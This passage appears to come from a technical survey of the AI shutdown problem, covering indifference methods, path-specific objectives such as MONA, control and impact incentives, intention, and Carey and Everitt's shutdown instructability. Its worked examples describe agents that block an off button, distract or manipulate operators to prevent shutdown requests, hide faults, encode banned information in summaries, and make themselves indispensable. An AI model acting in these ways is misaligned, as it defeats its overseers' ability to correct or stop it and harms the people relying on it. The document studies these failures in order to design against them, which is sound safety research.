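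In the running example, the 10 for finishing the task comes after the agent's first action, so an agent trained this way would not count it when deciding whether to block the button. It would block only if the overseer's approval of blocking outweighed the penalty of 1.

Two of the experiments with MONA used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but overly simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got lower measured rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

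In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent was unaffected, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

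A further test shows why a default must not depend on the agent's action. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with the decision that a frozen copy of the decision-maker made after reading it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy's decision depended on them.

The experiment closest to tampering with an off switch used a small grid world and no language model. A camera ends the episode when it detects the agent pushing a box into a hole, so an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocks the camera and pushes in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original project's released data to confirm that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with this behaviour 91.5% of the time and MONA 0.0% of the time.

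Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples what to approve. No agent went back to blocking the camera often, and the best one never blocked it. But that agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. They had mostly not learned the task, so the result gives little evidence about whether a fully trained agent would exploit a learned overseer.

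*Resist and Update* (2026) makes a similar cut in a language model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text) rather than in its training objective. It addresses cases where pressure that carries no evidence, such as a user's wish for a particular answer, changes what the model reports. The method runs the model on a version of the prompt with that pressure neutralised. It then holds the parts of the activations that determine the model's answer, confidence and caveats close to their values from that run.

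The neutral prompt plays the same role as a default action. Models from three families resisted pressure but still changed their answers in response to real evidence. The method also worked on a separate benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the benefit disappeared when the researchers compressed the two runs into one, because the model then lacked the information from the neutral run.

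## Influence on the button that remains without an incentive

Indifference methods and path-specific objectives remove an agent's incentive to influence its button. Actions the agent takes for other reasons may still change whether anyone presses the button.

### A faster method that distracts the operator

Suppose the agent in the running example has a fourth action, a faster way of doing the task. It gives the agent 12 instead of 10 if nobody presses the button, and it carries no penalty. It also fills the operator's screen with status messages, which happen to be distracting. The chance of a press falls from 30% to 5%, and the operator presses the button only when the background number is 1, just as when the agent blocks the button.

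| Objective | Leave | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 × 10 = 7 | 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 |
| Path-specific, with "leave" as the default | 7 | 0.70 × 12 = 8.4 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 12 |
| Causal indifference | 10 | 12 |

The agent picks the faster method under all four objectives. Under the ordinary objective, part of its gain comes from influencing the button, since its utility would fall from 11.4 to 8.4 if the button behaved as it does under "leave". Under the other three, it gains nothing from that influence, but the operator is just as distracted.

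This can leave people worse off. Suppose that the finished task is harmful and worth −10 to them on background numbers 1 to 6, when the operator would press an untouched button. Otherwise, they value the finished task as the agent does. If the agent leaves the button alone, they get 7 on average. With the faster method they get 0.70 × 12 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.9, because the agent does harm without being stopped on a quarter of all occasions.

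Removing the incentive still changes some of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent could also use a fast method that is worth 12.1 and keeps the operator attentive. The path-specific agent would switch to it, scoring 8.47 instead of 8.4. The ordinary agent would keep distracting the operator unless the new method were worth more than about 16.3. An agent with no incentive on the button won't give up any value either to distract the operator or to avoid distracting them. If the distracting method were worth only 10.01, the path-specific agent would still prefer it to leaving the button alone.

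The same indifference affects what the agent tells people. If the time spent warning the operator about a fault lowered the path-specific agent's score by 0.1, the agent would score 6.9 for warning and 7 for staying silent. Carey and Everitt criticize causal indifference for giving an agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained on a path-specific objective may systematically affect a delicate variable as a side effect. They therefore also require the variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet.

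They also compare it to the protections on a computer system. Making users type out a phrase before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't hinder an attacker, whereas a secret password prevents accidents and hinders attackers. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are protected only against accidents, because these objectives give the agent no reason to attack them.

A single example can show that a variable is unstable, as the faster method does for the operator's decision to press and random recommendations did for users' tastes in the simulation described earlier. Showing that a variable is stable is much harder. If a variable is easy to harm deliberately, an agent might take one of the harmful actions for an unrelated reason, so the designer has to argue about which actions the agent will have reason to take. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any proof of stability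 is contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

Testing offers only limited protection. If a designer tries 300 methods at random and none distracts the operator, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all methods do. But the agent doesn't choose at random. If it can search thousands of methods for the one with the highest reward, it may find one of the rare ones that distract the operator.

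Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that can be isolated, such as the machinery that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. It may also be possible to isolate the wiring of an off switch. The operator's judgement is harder to isolate, because the operator has to watch the agent to judge it.

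### When the button and the utility are correlated

The faster method distracts the operator by coincidence, but speed and distraction may be systematically connected. Suppose the agent has 100 methods, of which 10 distract the operator. If speed had nothing to do with distraction, the fastest method would have a 10% chance of being distracting. But if some methods are fast because they skip the reports that keep the operator informed, the 10 distracting methods may also be the 10 fastest. The agent then always picks one of them, although it gains nothing from the distraction.

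Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), trace this kind of problem to mutual information, a measure of how much observing one variable reveals about another. In their example, a mobile game's AI chooses each new player's first opponent and tries to maximise spending on weapons. If the opponent wins with a flashy, expensive weapon, the player may overrate that weapon and buy it. To prevent this, the designer rewards the AI for the purchases it predicts the player would make with their original ranking of the weapons.

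This works if the choice is between a plain sword and an expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same thing about sword fighting from either opponent, and only the player's ranking of the swords differs. With the original ranking restored, the AI predicts that the player would buy the plain sword, so it has no reason to show off the expensive one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it both overrates maces and starts to learn how to use one. The AI has to predict what a player with the new knowledge but the old ranking would buy, and it has never seen such a player. Its data don't show whether the ranking or the knowledge causes purchases. If the ranking does, restoring the old ranking removes the gain from promoting the mace. If the knowledge does, restoring the old ranking changes nothing, and the AI continues to promote the mace.

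More data may not solve the problem. The AI might eventually meet a player who learns to use the mace without overrating it, but such players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on this one artist.

An off switch raises the same difficulty if the designer protects the operator's opinion of the agent instead of the press itself. Suppose the agent can put on a light show, at a cost of 1, that reassures the operator and draws their eyes away from the button. Each past show did both and cut the chance of a press from 30% to 5%. If reassurance causes the drop in the agent's model, restoring the operator's default opinion brings the chance back to 30%. The show then scores 6, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone, so the agent doesn't put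 it on. If the averted eyes cause the drop in the model, the chance stays at 5% and the show scores 8.5, so the agent puts it on.

Protecting the press itself avoids this ambiguity in the running example. Each action is sometimes followed by a press and sometimes not, so the agent can learn the value of each action both with and without a press. It could not learn this if one of its actions always prevented a press.

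In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, the researchers who defined control incentives agreed that an agent can influence a variable even without an incentive to control it. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to distinguish such incentives from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. This depends on the agent's model being wrong about a case it has never observed. With the faster method, the agent distracts the operator even if its model is right about everything.

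### A case that defeats both indifference methods

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human's preferences matter as well as the agent's. The human is equally likely to want the agent to stop or continue, and equally likely to be susceptible to manipulation or not. The agent first decides whether to manipulate the human, then sees whether the human has asked it to halt, and finally halts or continues.

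| The human wants the agent to | Susceptible | Request without manipulation | Request after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | No | No | No |
| Continue | Yes | No | No |
| Stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | Yes | Yes | No |

The four cases are equally likely, so manipulation cuts the chance of a request from 50% to 25%. (The table follows Carey and Everitt's description. The formula they print for the request, which also appears in Carey's thesis, does the opposite, since it makes the human's requests accurate only after manipulation.)

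If there is no request, the agent gets 1 for continuing, plus a bonus if it has manipulated the human. If there is a request, it gets -1 for continuing and 0 for halting, with no bonus either way. The bonus can be any positive number, and we use 0.5.

- Under utility indifference, the agent chooses its first action as if no request will come. Manipulating is worth 1.5 and not manipulating is worth 1.
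- Under causal indifference, the agent gets 0 in the world with a request by halting, so adding the two worlds again gives 1.5 and 1.
- Under a path-specific objective that has not manipulating as its default, the agent expects no request half the time. Manipulating scores 0.75 and not manipulating scores 0.5.

The agent manipulates the human in all three cases and then obeys any request the human still makes. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to a human who wants it and −4 to one who does not, and halting is worth 0. These values differ from Carey and Everitt's, which make continuing harmful even to a human who wants it. The human's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 without manipulation and 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5 with it, which is worse than the 0 from always halting.

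The bonus in the example could represent any advantage of an action that happens to make people less likely to ask for a halt, such as the extra 2 from the faster method, so the example doesn't depend on rewarding manipulation directly. For a chatbot, emotionally intense conversations might both get higher ratings and make users less inclined to leave. The bonus can also be tiny, because none of the three objectives penalises harm to the human's judgement.

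The example violates Carey and Everitt's condition that the human remain vigilant, so it doesn't contradict their results on when indifference methods lead to safe shutdown. It shows how much those results depend on that condition, because without it an agent can lack any incentive to influence the human's request and still make the request unreliable.

### Impact incentives

The impact incentive, mentioned earlier as a formal notion close to a ban on all influence, also counts side effects. Carey's definition uses a baseline policy π′, a distance δ between values of the variable and a threshold c > 0. There is an impact incentive on B if every optimal policy π satisfies

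E[δ(B^π(ε), B^π′(ε))] > c for some background values ε,

where B^π(ε) is what happens to the button under policy π.

For the faster method, let the baseline be "leave", and let the distance be 1 if the button behaves differently under the two policies and 0 otherwise. On background numbers 2 to 6, someone presses the button under "leave" but nobody does under the faster method, so the distance is 1. Because a single background number is enough, however rare it is, there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

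A diagram admits an impact incentive on B if and only if the agent's decision has a directed path to B and a directed path to a utility node. Unlike the paths behind a control incentive, these need not be part of a single path through B. There can be no impact incentive if either path is missing. Without a path from the decision to B, the button behaves the same way under every policy. Without a path to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. If both paths exist, one can build a model in which B and the utility each copy the decision, so that every optimal policy changes B.

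To apply this test to a path-specific agent, one can draw two buttons. The real button depends on the agent's action but has no arrow to the agent's utility. The hypothetical button behaves as the button would under the default action, and it affects the utility. Since the agent's action influences both the real button and the utility, the diagram admits an impact incentive on the real button. It does not admit a control incentive, because no path runs through the real button to the utility.

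A designer could respond by penalizing changes to the button. Suppose the path-specific agent loses λ whenever the button behaves differently than it would have under "leave". The faster method changes the button's behavior 25% of the time, so it scores 8.4 − 0.25λ. The agent leaves the button alone if λ is above 5.6.

But Carey points out that such a penalty creates a control incentive, because it gives the agent a reason to keep the variable close to its baseline. With a button, this could encourage the agent to hide its mistakes. Suppose a warehouse robot tries a new method and drops a crate, where the old method would have caused no accident and no press. The operator will press the button if they see the broken crate. If λ is 6, the robot can avoid a penalty of 6 by hiding the crate, because the button then stays unpressed, as it would have under the old method.

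A complete ban on impact would also forbid some honest reports of faults, because they affect the button compared with a baseline of saying nothing. The designer could choose a baseline in which the agent reports every fault, so that staying silent would count as the impact. But the designer would then have to specify in advance everything a well-behaved agent would tell its operator, and how.

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the designer worries about deliberate manipulation but accepts other changes to a variable. An impact penalty is better when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants the agent to prevent any departure from that, including those other people cause. An off switch does not meet these conditions for an impact penalty, for the same reasons that a press is a delicate variable.

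Designers can also penalize the difference between the variable's probability distributions under the two policies. Carey notes that they can measure these distributions by experiment, without comparing hypothetical outcomes on a single occasion. For a button, however, this method would not penalize an agent that changes the occasions on which the button is pressed without changing the overall probability of a press, as in an earlier example.

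### Intention

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a formal definition of intention, which separates an agent's reasons for acting from the side effects of its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises their definition because the original implies that an agent can intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. Value of control has a similar problem.

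They start from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if it were going to be destroyed anyway.

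Ward and colleagues then refine this definition in two ways. First, an agent may have several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone, so they look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the other action just as good. They exclude side effects by requiring that no smaller set would be enough. Second, they restrict the guarantee to particular background values, so that an agent doesn't count as intending something that would have happened by chance whatever it did.

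The faster method requires the first refinement because the ordinary agent has two reasons to choose it. The table gives the value of leaving the button alone if doing so also had one or both of the faster method's effects.

| Effects guaranteed under "leave" | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 |
| Higher payment of 12 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Lower chance of a press | 9.5 | 7 |
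| Both | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The ordinary agent gets 11.4 from the faster method. "Leave" matches this only with both of that method's effects, the higher payment and the lower chance of a press, so the agent intends both. The path-specific agent scores 8.4 for the faster method, and "leave" matches this with the higher payment alone. For this agent, the distraction is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car.

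Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an intention to influence a variable under the same condition as a control incentive, namely a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. But the diagram for intention represents what the agent believes. They illustrate this with an example from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, an ordinary agent that doesn't know that the faster method distracts the operator has an incentive to prevent a press but does not intend to prevent one.

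Because an agent's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also define intention by how the agent's behaviour would change if its environment changed. The two definitions agree if the agent adapts optimally to such changes and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Ward and colleagues use the behavioural definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models.

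For an off switch, a tester could offer the agent the attentive method with a reward of 12.1. An agent that distracts the operator only for speed would change to this method, but one that also wants fewer presses would not. Just disconnecting the button would not distinguish the two agents, because both would still prefer the faster method for its higher reward.

### Which notion matches "does not try to"

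Trying to prevent a button press ordinarily means acting in order to prevent it, so intention is closest to the wording of the requirement and impact is furthest from it. An agent that reports its own faults has an impact on the button but isn't trying to control it, unless it reports them in order to get the button pressed.

The absence of a control incentive is still a better target for a designer. It doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent can't meet it merely by being ignorant of something it might later learn. It is also stricter, because it excludes agents that leave the button alone only to avoid a penalty for interfering. If neither the real environment nor the agent's model of it contains a path from its decision through the button to the agent's utility, both the incentive and the intention are absent.

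Neither notion rules out the faster method. The legal idea of indirect intent could cover it, because it includes side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. An agent that knew the faster method would distract the operator would then be responsible for the distraction. But indirect intent could also cover an agent that reports a serious fault, since that agent may be just as certain that the operator will press the button. The important difference is that the report helps the operator judge whether to stop the agent, while the distraction makes that judgement worse.

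## Defining human control by obedience, vigilance and caution

A definition based on incentives doesn't distinguish side effects that help an operator decide whether to stop an agent from those that make the decision worse. Carey and Everitt's alternative looks at what happens to the human. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if the three conditions for safe shutdown mentioned earlier hold: the agent is obedient, the human is vigilant and halting is harmless.

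### The shutdown problem as a diagram

The diagram has two decisions, like the earlier example of an agent that sees the button before it decides whether to halt. It must contain a directed path

D → … → B → … → H → … → S → … → U.

The agent may act at D in ways that affect the human. B is the human's request, and H is the agent's decision whether to obey. S is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is now the human's utility instead of the agent's, and 0 is its neutral level. The diagram does not specify the agent's objective.

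Separating H from S allows for an agent that decides to halt but can't, because it has built a subagent that ignores requests. It also allows for a human who pulls the plug, which stops the agent whatever it decides. The human may follow any rule for making requests, rational or not.

The model has only one request, but Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer interaction as a series of such problems. At each step, D stands for everything the agent has done so far.

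### The three conditions

Let k be what the human knows when deciding whether to ask for a halt, and let U_{S=0} be the human's utility if the agent shuts down at that point. The conditions are:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(B = 1)) = 1. The agent would certainly shut down if asked, even on occasions when the human does not in fact ask.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the human asks for a halt (B = 1) whenever E[U | k] < E[U_{S=0} | k].
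- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Vigilance is a property of the human that the agent has to ensure. The expectations depend on the agent's actual policy, including its later actions. A human may request shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always requests it is vigilant even without any information. Better information lets the human stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Caution concerns an average, so halting may do harm on some occasions if it does enough good on others.

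### A chatbot that can reverse its user's requests

In Carey and Everitt's example, a user is equally likely to like or dislike talking to a chatbot. The user gets 1 if a conversation they like continues, −1 if one they dislike continues, and 0 if the chatbot halts. Without manipulation, the user asks the chatbot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation, but a manipulated user asks it to stop exactly when they like the conversation. The chatbot then either obeys or does the opposite of what the user asked.

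| Policy | User's expected utility | Obedient | User vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, obey | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Don't manipulate, invert | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate, invert | 1/2 | No | Yes |

The second and third policies show what can happen without vigilance or without obedience. In both cases, the chatbot continues exactly when the user dislikes the conversation.

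The fourth policy reverses the request twice, so the chatbot stops exactly when the user wants it to. The user counts as vigilant because this behaviour gives them no reason to ask for anything else. The policy is as good for the user as the first one and fails only on obedience.

Halting always gives the user 0 here, so all four policies are cautious. Suppose instead that an incautious warehouse robot rearranges the stock so that only the robot can find anything. The company loses 4 if the robot continues, but would lose 10 if it shut down. The managers are therefore vigilant even if they never ask it to stop, and the robot would obey if they did, but the company still loses 4. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to exclude agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

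### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0. To prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, let A be the set of values of k for which the human expects less utility from the agent's policy than from a halt.

1. If k is in A, a vigilant human asks for a halt and an obedient agent shuts down. The human therefore gets U_{S=0}.
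2. If k is not in A, then E[U | k] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | k] by the definition of A.
3. Averaging over all values of k gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The first three steps show that the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. Only the last step uses caution.

Vigilance can require constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore also define shutdown alignment, under which the agent shuts down whenever k is in A, whether or not anyone asks it to. Step 1 then follows directly, so a cautious and shutdown aligned policy is also beneficial. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is shutdown aligned.

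Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A weaker converse holds for a cautious agent that doesn't always shut down and can reliably shut down when it chooses to. The agent must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that, if the human asks it to shut down or might not be vigilant, it can't rule out that shutting down is better. Such an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the human vigilant and obeys the shutdown requests that actually occur.

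### If the human's values change

The two beneficial chatbots would have very different results for the user if the user's values changed. Suppose the user makes the same requests but now cares only about obedience, gaining 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and losing 1 if it does the opposite. The chatbot that obeys without manipulating the user gives them 1, and the one that manipulates them and does the opposite of what they ask gives −1. Shutting the chatbot down regardless of the request would match it half the time, for an average of 0.

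A policy is non-obstructive for a set of changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. Carey and Everitt take this idea from Alexander Turner, who suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant whenever they were vigilant before.

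One half of the proof reuses the first three steps above. The human is still vigilant after the change, and whether the agent obeys a request doesn't depend on the human's values. The other half starts with a policy that has some lapse in obedience or vigilance, then changes the human's values to make that lapse extremely harmful. For example, if an agent ignores 1 request in 1,000 and each ignored request lowers the human's utility by 1 million, the average loss per request is 1,000. Carey and Everitt use this result to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability 1.

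The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance excludes some important cases. Suppose people always value the finished task in the running example at 10, so every press is a mistake. An agent that blocks the button still satisfies vigilance, because nobody has a good reason to press it. If people later came to dislike the task, the block would prevent many of the presses they needed. But that change doesn't preserve vigilance, so the agent can still be non-obstructive in the theorem's sense.

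### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest expected reward E[R] among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. R can be any reward for the task. If at least one policy meets the conditions, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by construction.

In the earlier example where both indifference methods fail, manipulation violates vigilance, so the constrained agent doesn't manipulate anyone, no matter how large the bonus is. With that example's payoffs, the human's expected utility is 0.5 instead of −0.5.

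The constraints can be very demanding. Suppose an operator would overlook one harmful case in a million whatever the agent did. The agent could satisfy vigilance only by preventing the harm or shutting itself down in that case. If it couldn't identify the case in advance, it might have to shut down every time.

Carey and Everitt themselves raise the more basic objection that an algorithm needs to know the human's true utility to enforce vigilance and caution, because both conditions refer to it. A designer who knew that utility could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for an off switch, which is meant to protect people when the designer gets their values wrong.

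Carey and Everitt suggest that other methods might approximate the two conditions without full knowledge of human values. For instance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Penalties for large or irreversible effects might help with caution. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

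Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which can be hard to write, as in the earlier building site example.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) criticises causal influence diagram approaches for assuming access to the human's utility. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, in descending order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large effects, and doing the task. Their weights keep the task from overriding the four safety objectives. In a single round, the best policy always waits for the human and tells the truth.

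However, Nayebi's proof that this benefits the human assumes vigilance and caution. Without these assumptions, an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or be beneficial without being corrigible. The design therefore makes the agent obedient without knowledge of the human's values, but it doesn't ensure that the human asks for a halt at the right times.

### When a better-informed human gets less deference

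Requiring obedience can make an agent perform worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that an agent that infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences can do better than one that follows their instructions literally. But this advantage depends on the agent's model of the person. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person is equally likely to want each of three actions, and the agent can manipulate what the person reports.

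In one model, manipulation shifts every report to the next action on the list, and in the other it has no effect on reports. An agent that maximises the person's expected utility manipulates them and then interprets their report using the model it thinks is more likely. If it is right, the person's expected utility is above 2/3, but if it is wrong, their expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves the person alone and does as they ask gives them an expected utility of 2/3 in both models.

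An AI may also avoid shutdown because it knows something the human doesn't. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

In its example, an AI has some code that may delete a user's files. The user's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely. Only the AI sees the code's type. It can run the code immediately or wait for the user to allow or stop it. The user and the AI get the same payoff, which is 0 if the code doesn't run.

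| Version | Payoff for running code A | Payoff for running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The average payoff is highest, at 1, when the AI always waits and the user allows the code only on version 2.0.

Now suppose the user sees the full version number. If the AI always waited, the user would stop the code on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −2, and allow it on the other two. The average payoff would be 7/6. But the user would stop code A on version 1.0, where it would help, and allow it on version 1.1, where it would do harm. The AI does better by running code A immediately and waiting only with code B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

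The AI that always waits satisfies all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions, but the one that runs code A immediately does not, because the user has no chance to stop it. Requiring obedience therefore lowers utility by 1/6 of a unit here, although both agents are beneficial.

In this game, giving the user more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it doesn't necessarily make the AI more willing to wait. Letting the AI send the user more messages can also make it wait less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* leaves the question of whether such cases are common in practice to future work.

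### Comparison with the incentive definition

Carey and Everitt argue that shutdown instructability is easier to test than a definition based on intent. It concerns the agent's behaviour and its consequences, so testing it doesn't require access to the agent's internals or the assumption that the agent maximises utility. The definition of a control incentive, by contrast, refers to optimal policies for a known objective.

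The argument is strongest for obedience. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks, which comes close to the intervention do(B = 1). Their method also works with new benchmarks and recordings, whereas the fixed scenarios of other shutdown tests can leak into training data. But no finite number of tests can establish a probability of 1. Testing vigilance would also require knowing when halting is better for the human.

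A simpler behavioural definition, in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), requires only that the agent eventually shuts down. An agent can meet this definition and still resist shutdown for a while or inappropriately influence the decision to shut it down. According to the paper, shutdown instructability removes both problems.

The two definitions also permit different kinds of manipulation. Vigilance rules out side effects that keep people from asking for a halt when they need one, whereas the absence of a control incentive does not. However, a shutdown instructable agent may deliberately block unnecessary presses, provided that halting it remains safe. It may also provoke such presses, since vigilance allows extra requests.

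Shutdown instructability also allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it if the good outweighs the harm.

A cautious agent that ensures vigilance can sometimes avoid shutdown by withholding information, although they say it cannot, because vigilance depends only on what the human knows. For example, the status messages of the faster method from the previous section might keep the operator from seeing any sign of harm except on background number 1. On the other 19 numbers, the finished task is worth (14 × 12 − 5 × 10) / 19, or about 6.2, to people on average. The operator is therefore vigilant without pressing the button, although five of those cases are harmful.

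The agent meets all three conditions, but people get 5.9 on average instead of the 7 they would get if the agent left the button alone. The conditions guarantee only that people do no worse than the neutral level. If signs of the harm were on the screen and the operator overlooked them, the vigilance condition would fail.

To rule out a control incentive, a designer needs to know which variables affect which, but not what the human values. Carey notes that experts sometimes know this structure without knowing the numbers, because it often follows from how they designed the agent and its objective. To check shutdown instructability, a designer needs to know the probabilities, what the human will know, and how good or bad each outcome is for the human. The result of that check also holds only for a particular human and interaction. If a less attentive operator takes over, an agent may stop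 being shutdown instructable even though its program is unchanged.

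## Why source code alone does not settle the matter

An operator's attentiveness affects whether an agent is shutdown instructable, and the incentive definition also depends on facts outside the agent's program. Reading the source code may still settle the question of manipulation, depending on which claim the designer wants to check.

### Two claims about the same program

The claim "when the press signal arrives, the program enters its halt routine" describes how a program responds to a given input. A reviewer can check it by tracing the code from the signal to the routine, or by sending the signal and watching what happens. For a small program, the reviewer may be able to prove the claim for every state the program can reach. These checks assume little about anything outside the code, mainly that the processor carries out instructions correctly.

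The claim that a program does not bring about or prevent presses of the off switch is partly about the operator, the wiring, and how the program's outputs affect them. Suppose three warehouses run identical copies of a robot's program that sends the message "All clear" once a minute, whatever is happening. In each warehouse, the chance of a press would be 30% without the message.

| Where the message goes | Effect on the people there | Chance of a press |
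|---|---|---|
| A log file that nobody reads | None | 30% |
| The operator's screen | The operator trusts it and stops watching | 5% |
| A security desk | Guards take it for a sign of intrusion | 90% |

The program has no effect on button presses in the first warehouse, prevents them in the second and causes them in the third. All three copies halt when someone presses the button. A reviewer with only the code could confirm this, but could not tell which warehouse a copy came from.

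The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares expected utilities under the optimal policies of a model, so it applies to a decision problem and does not refer to code. In the first warehouse, no path leads from the message to the button, so no agent there has an incentive to control the button by sending the message. In the second, suppose sending the message lowers the agent's utility by 1 and the payoffs are otherwise those of the running example. The expected utility is then 8.5 if the agent sends the message and 7 if it stays silent, so the incentive is present even if the installed program never sends anything.

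To predict behaviour from an incentive, a designer therefore also needs a reason to think that the program chooses actions that do well on the objective in the model. If the program is a planner that explicitly compares actions, that can be the reason. For a trained program, the designer has to rely on the training process or on tests.

### What a reviewer can check in a planner

Suppose the agent in the running example is a short planning program. It contains a function that gives the button's behaviour for any action and background number, and another that gives the utility. For each available action, the program does the following:

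1. It goes through the 20 background numbers and computes how the button would behave on each if the agent left it alone.
2. It computes the utility of the available action, given that behaviour of the button.
3. It averages the 20 results.

The program then carries out the action with the highest average. These averages are the values of the path-specific objective from earlier, which are 7 for leaving the button alone and 6 for either blocking it or provoking a press. An ordinary planner differs only in step 1, where it computes the button's behaviour under each available action instead of under "leave". Its averages are 7 for leaving the button alone, 8.5 for blocking it and 0 for provoking a press, so it blocks the button.

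A reviewer can find this difference in the code by checking whether the action under consideration enters the button function, directly or through another function whose output the button function uses. If it does not, the proof from the section on control incentives applies to the planner's model, whatever numbers the model contains.

Reviewing the code shows only that, if the model is right, the agent has no incentive to manipulate the button. The review cannot show that the function named "button" describes the real button or the people who use it. It is also harder if the planner uses a neural network that predicts the whole future at once, because there may be no separate button function to inspect.

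### Successors and rewritten agents

A source code review covers only the program reviewed. If the planner can write a second program, that program needs the same objective, or it may block the button itself. It also needs a suitable world model. Suppose engineers give a rewritten version of the planner a new world model, in which the operator can also stop the robot by phone. The objective still removes the path through the button but leaves the path through the phone. The new version can therefore gain by keeping the phone line busy, even though the engineers copied the objective exactly.

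Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every agent that the original creates to obey shutdown, leave the switch alone and create only agents that do the same. To ensure this, the action that creates an agent copies the original's five objectives into the new agent.

The resulting guarantee holds over several rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning, but its conditions require the agent to discount the future so steeply that all later rounds together count for less than the current one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for agents that look further ahead. The bound on the chance of a violation also more than doubles with each extra round, unless the errors are zero.

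### Limits on general guarantees

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the button in every environment of a certain kind. These environments have three features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it gets a reward of 0 forever.
- It can rewire its reward, so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one.
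- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

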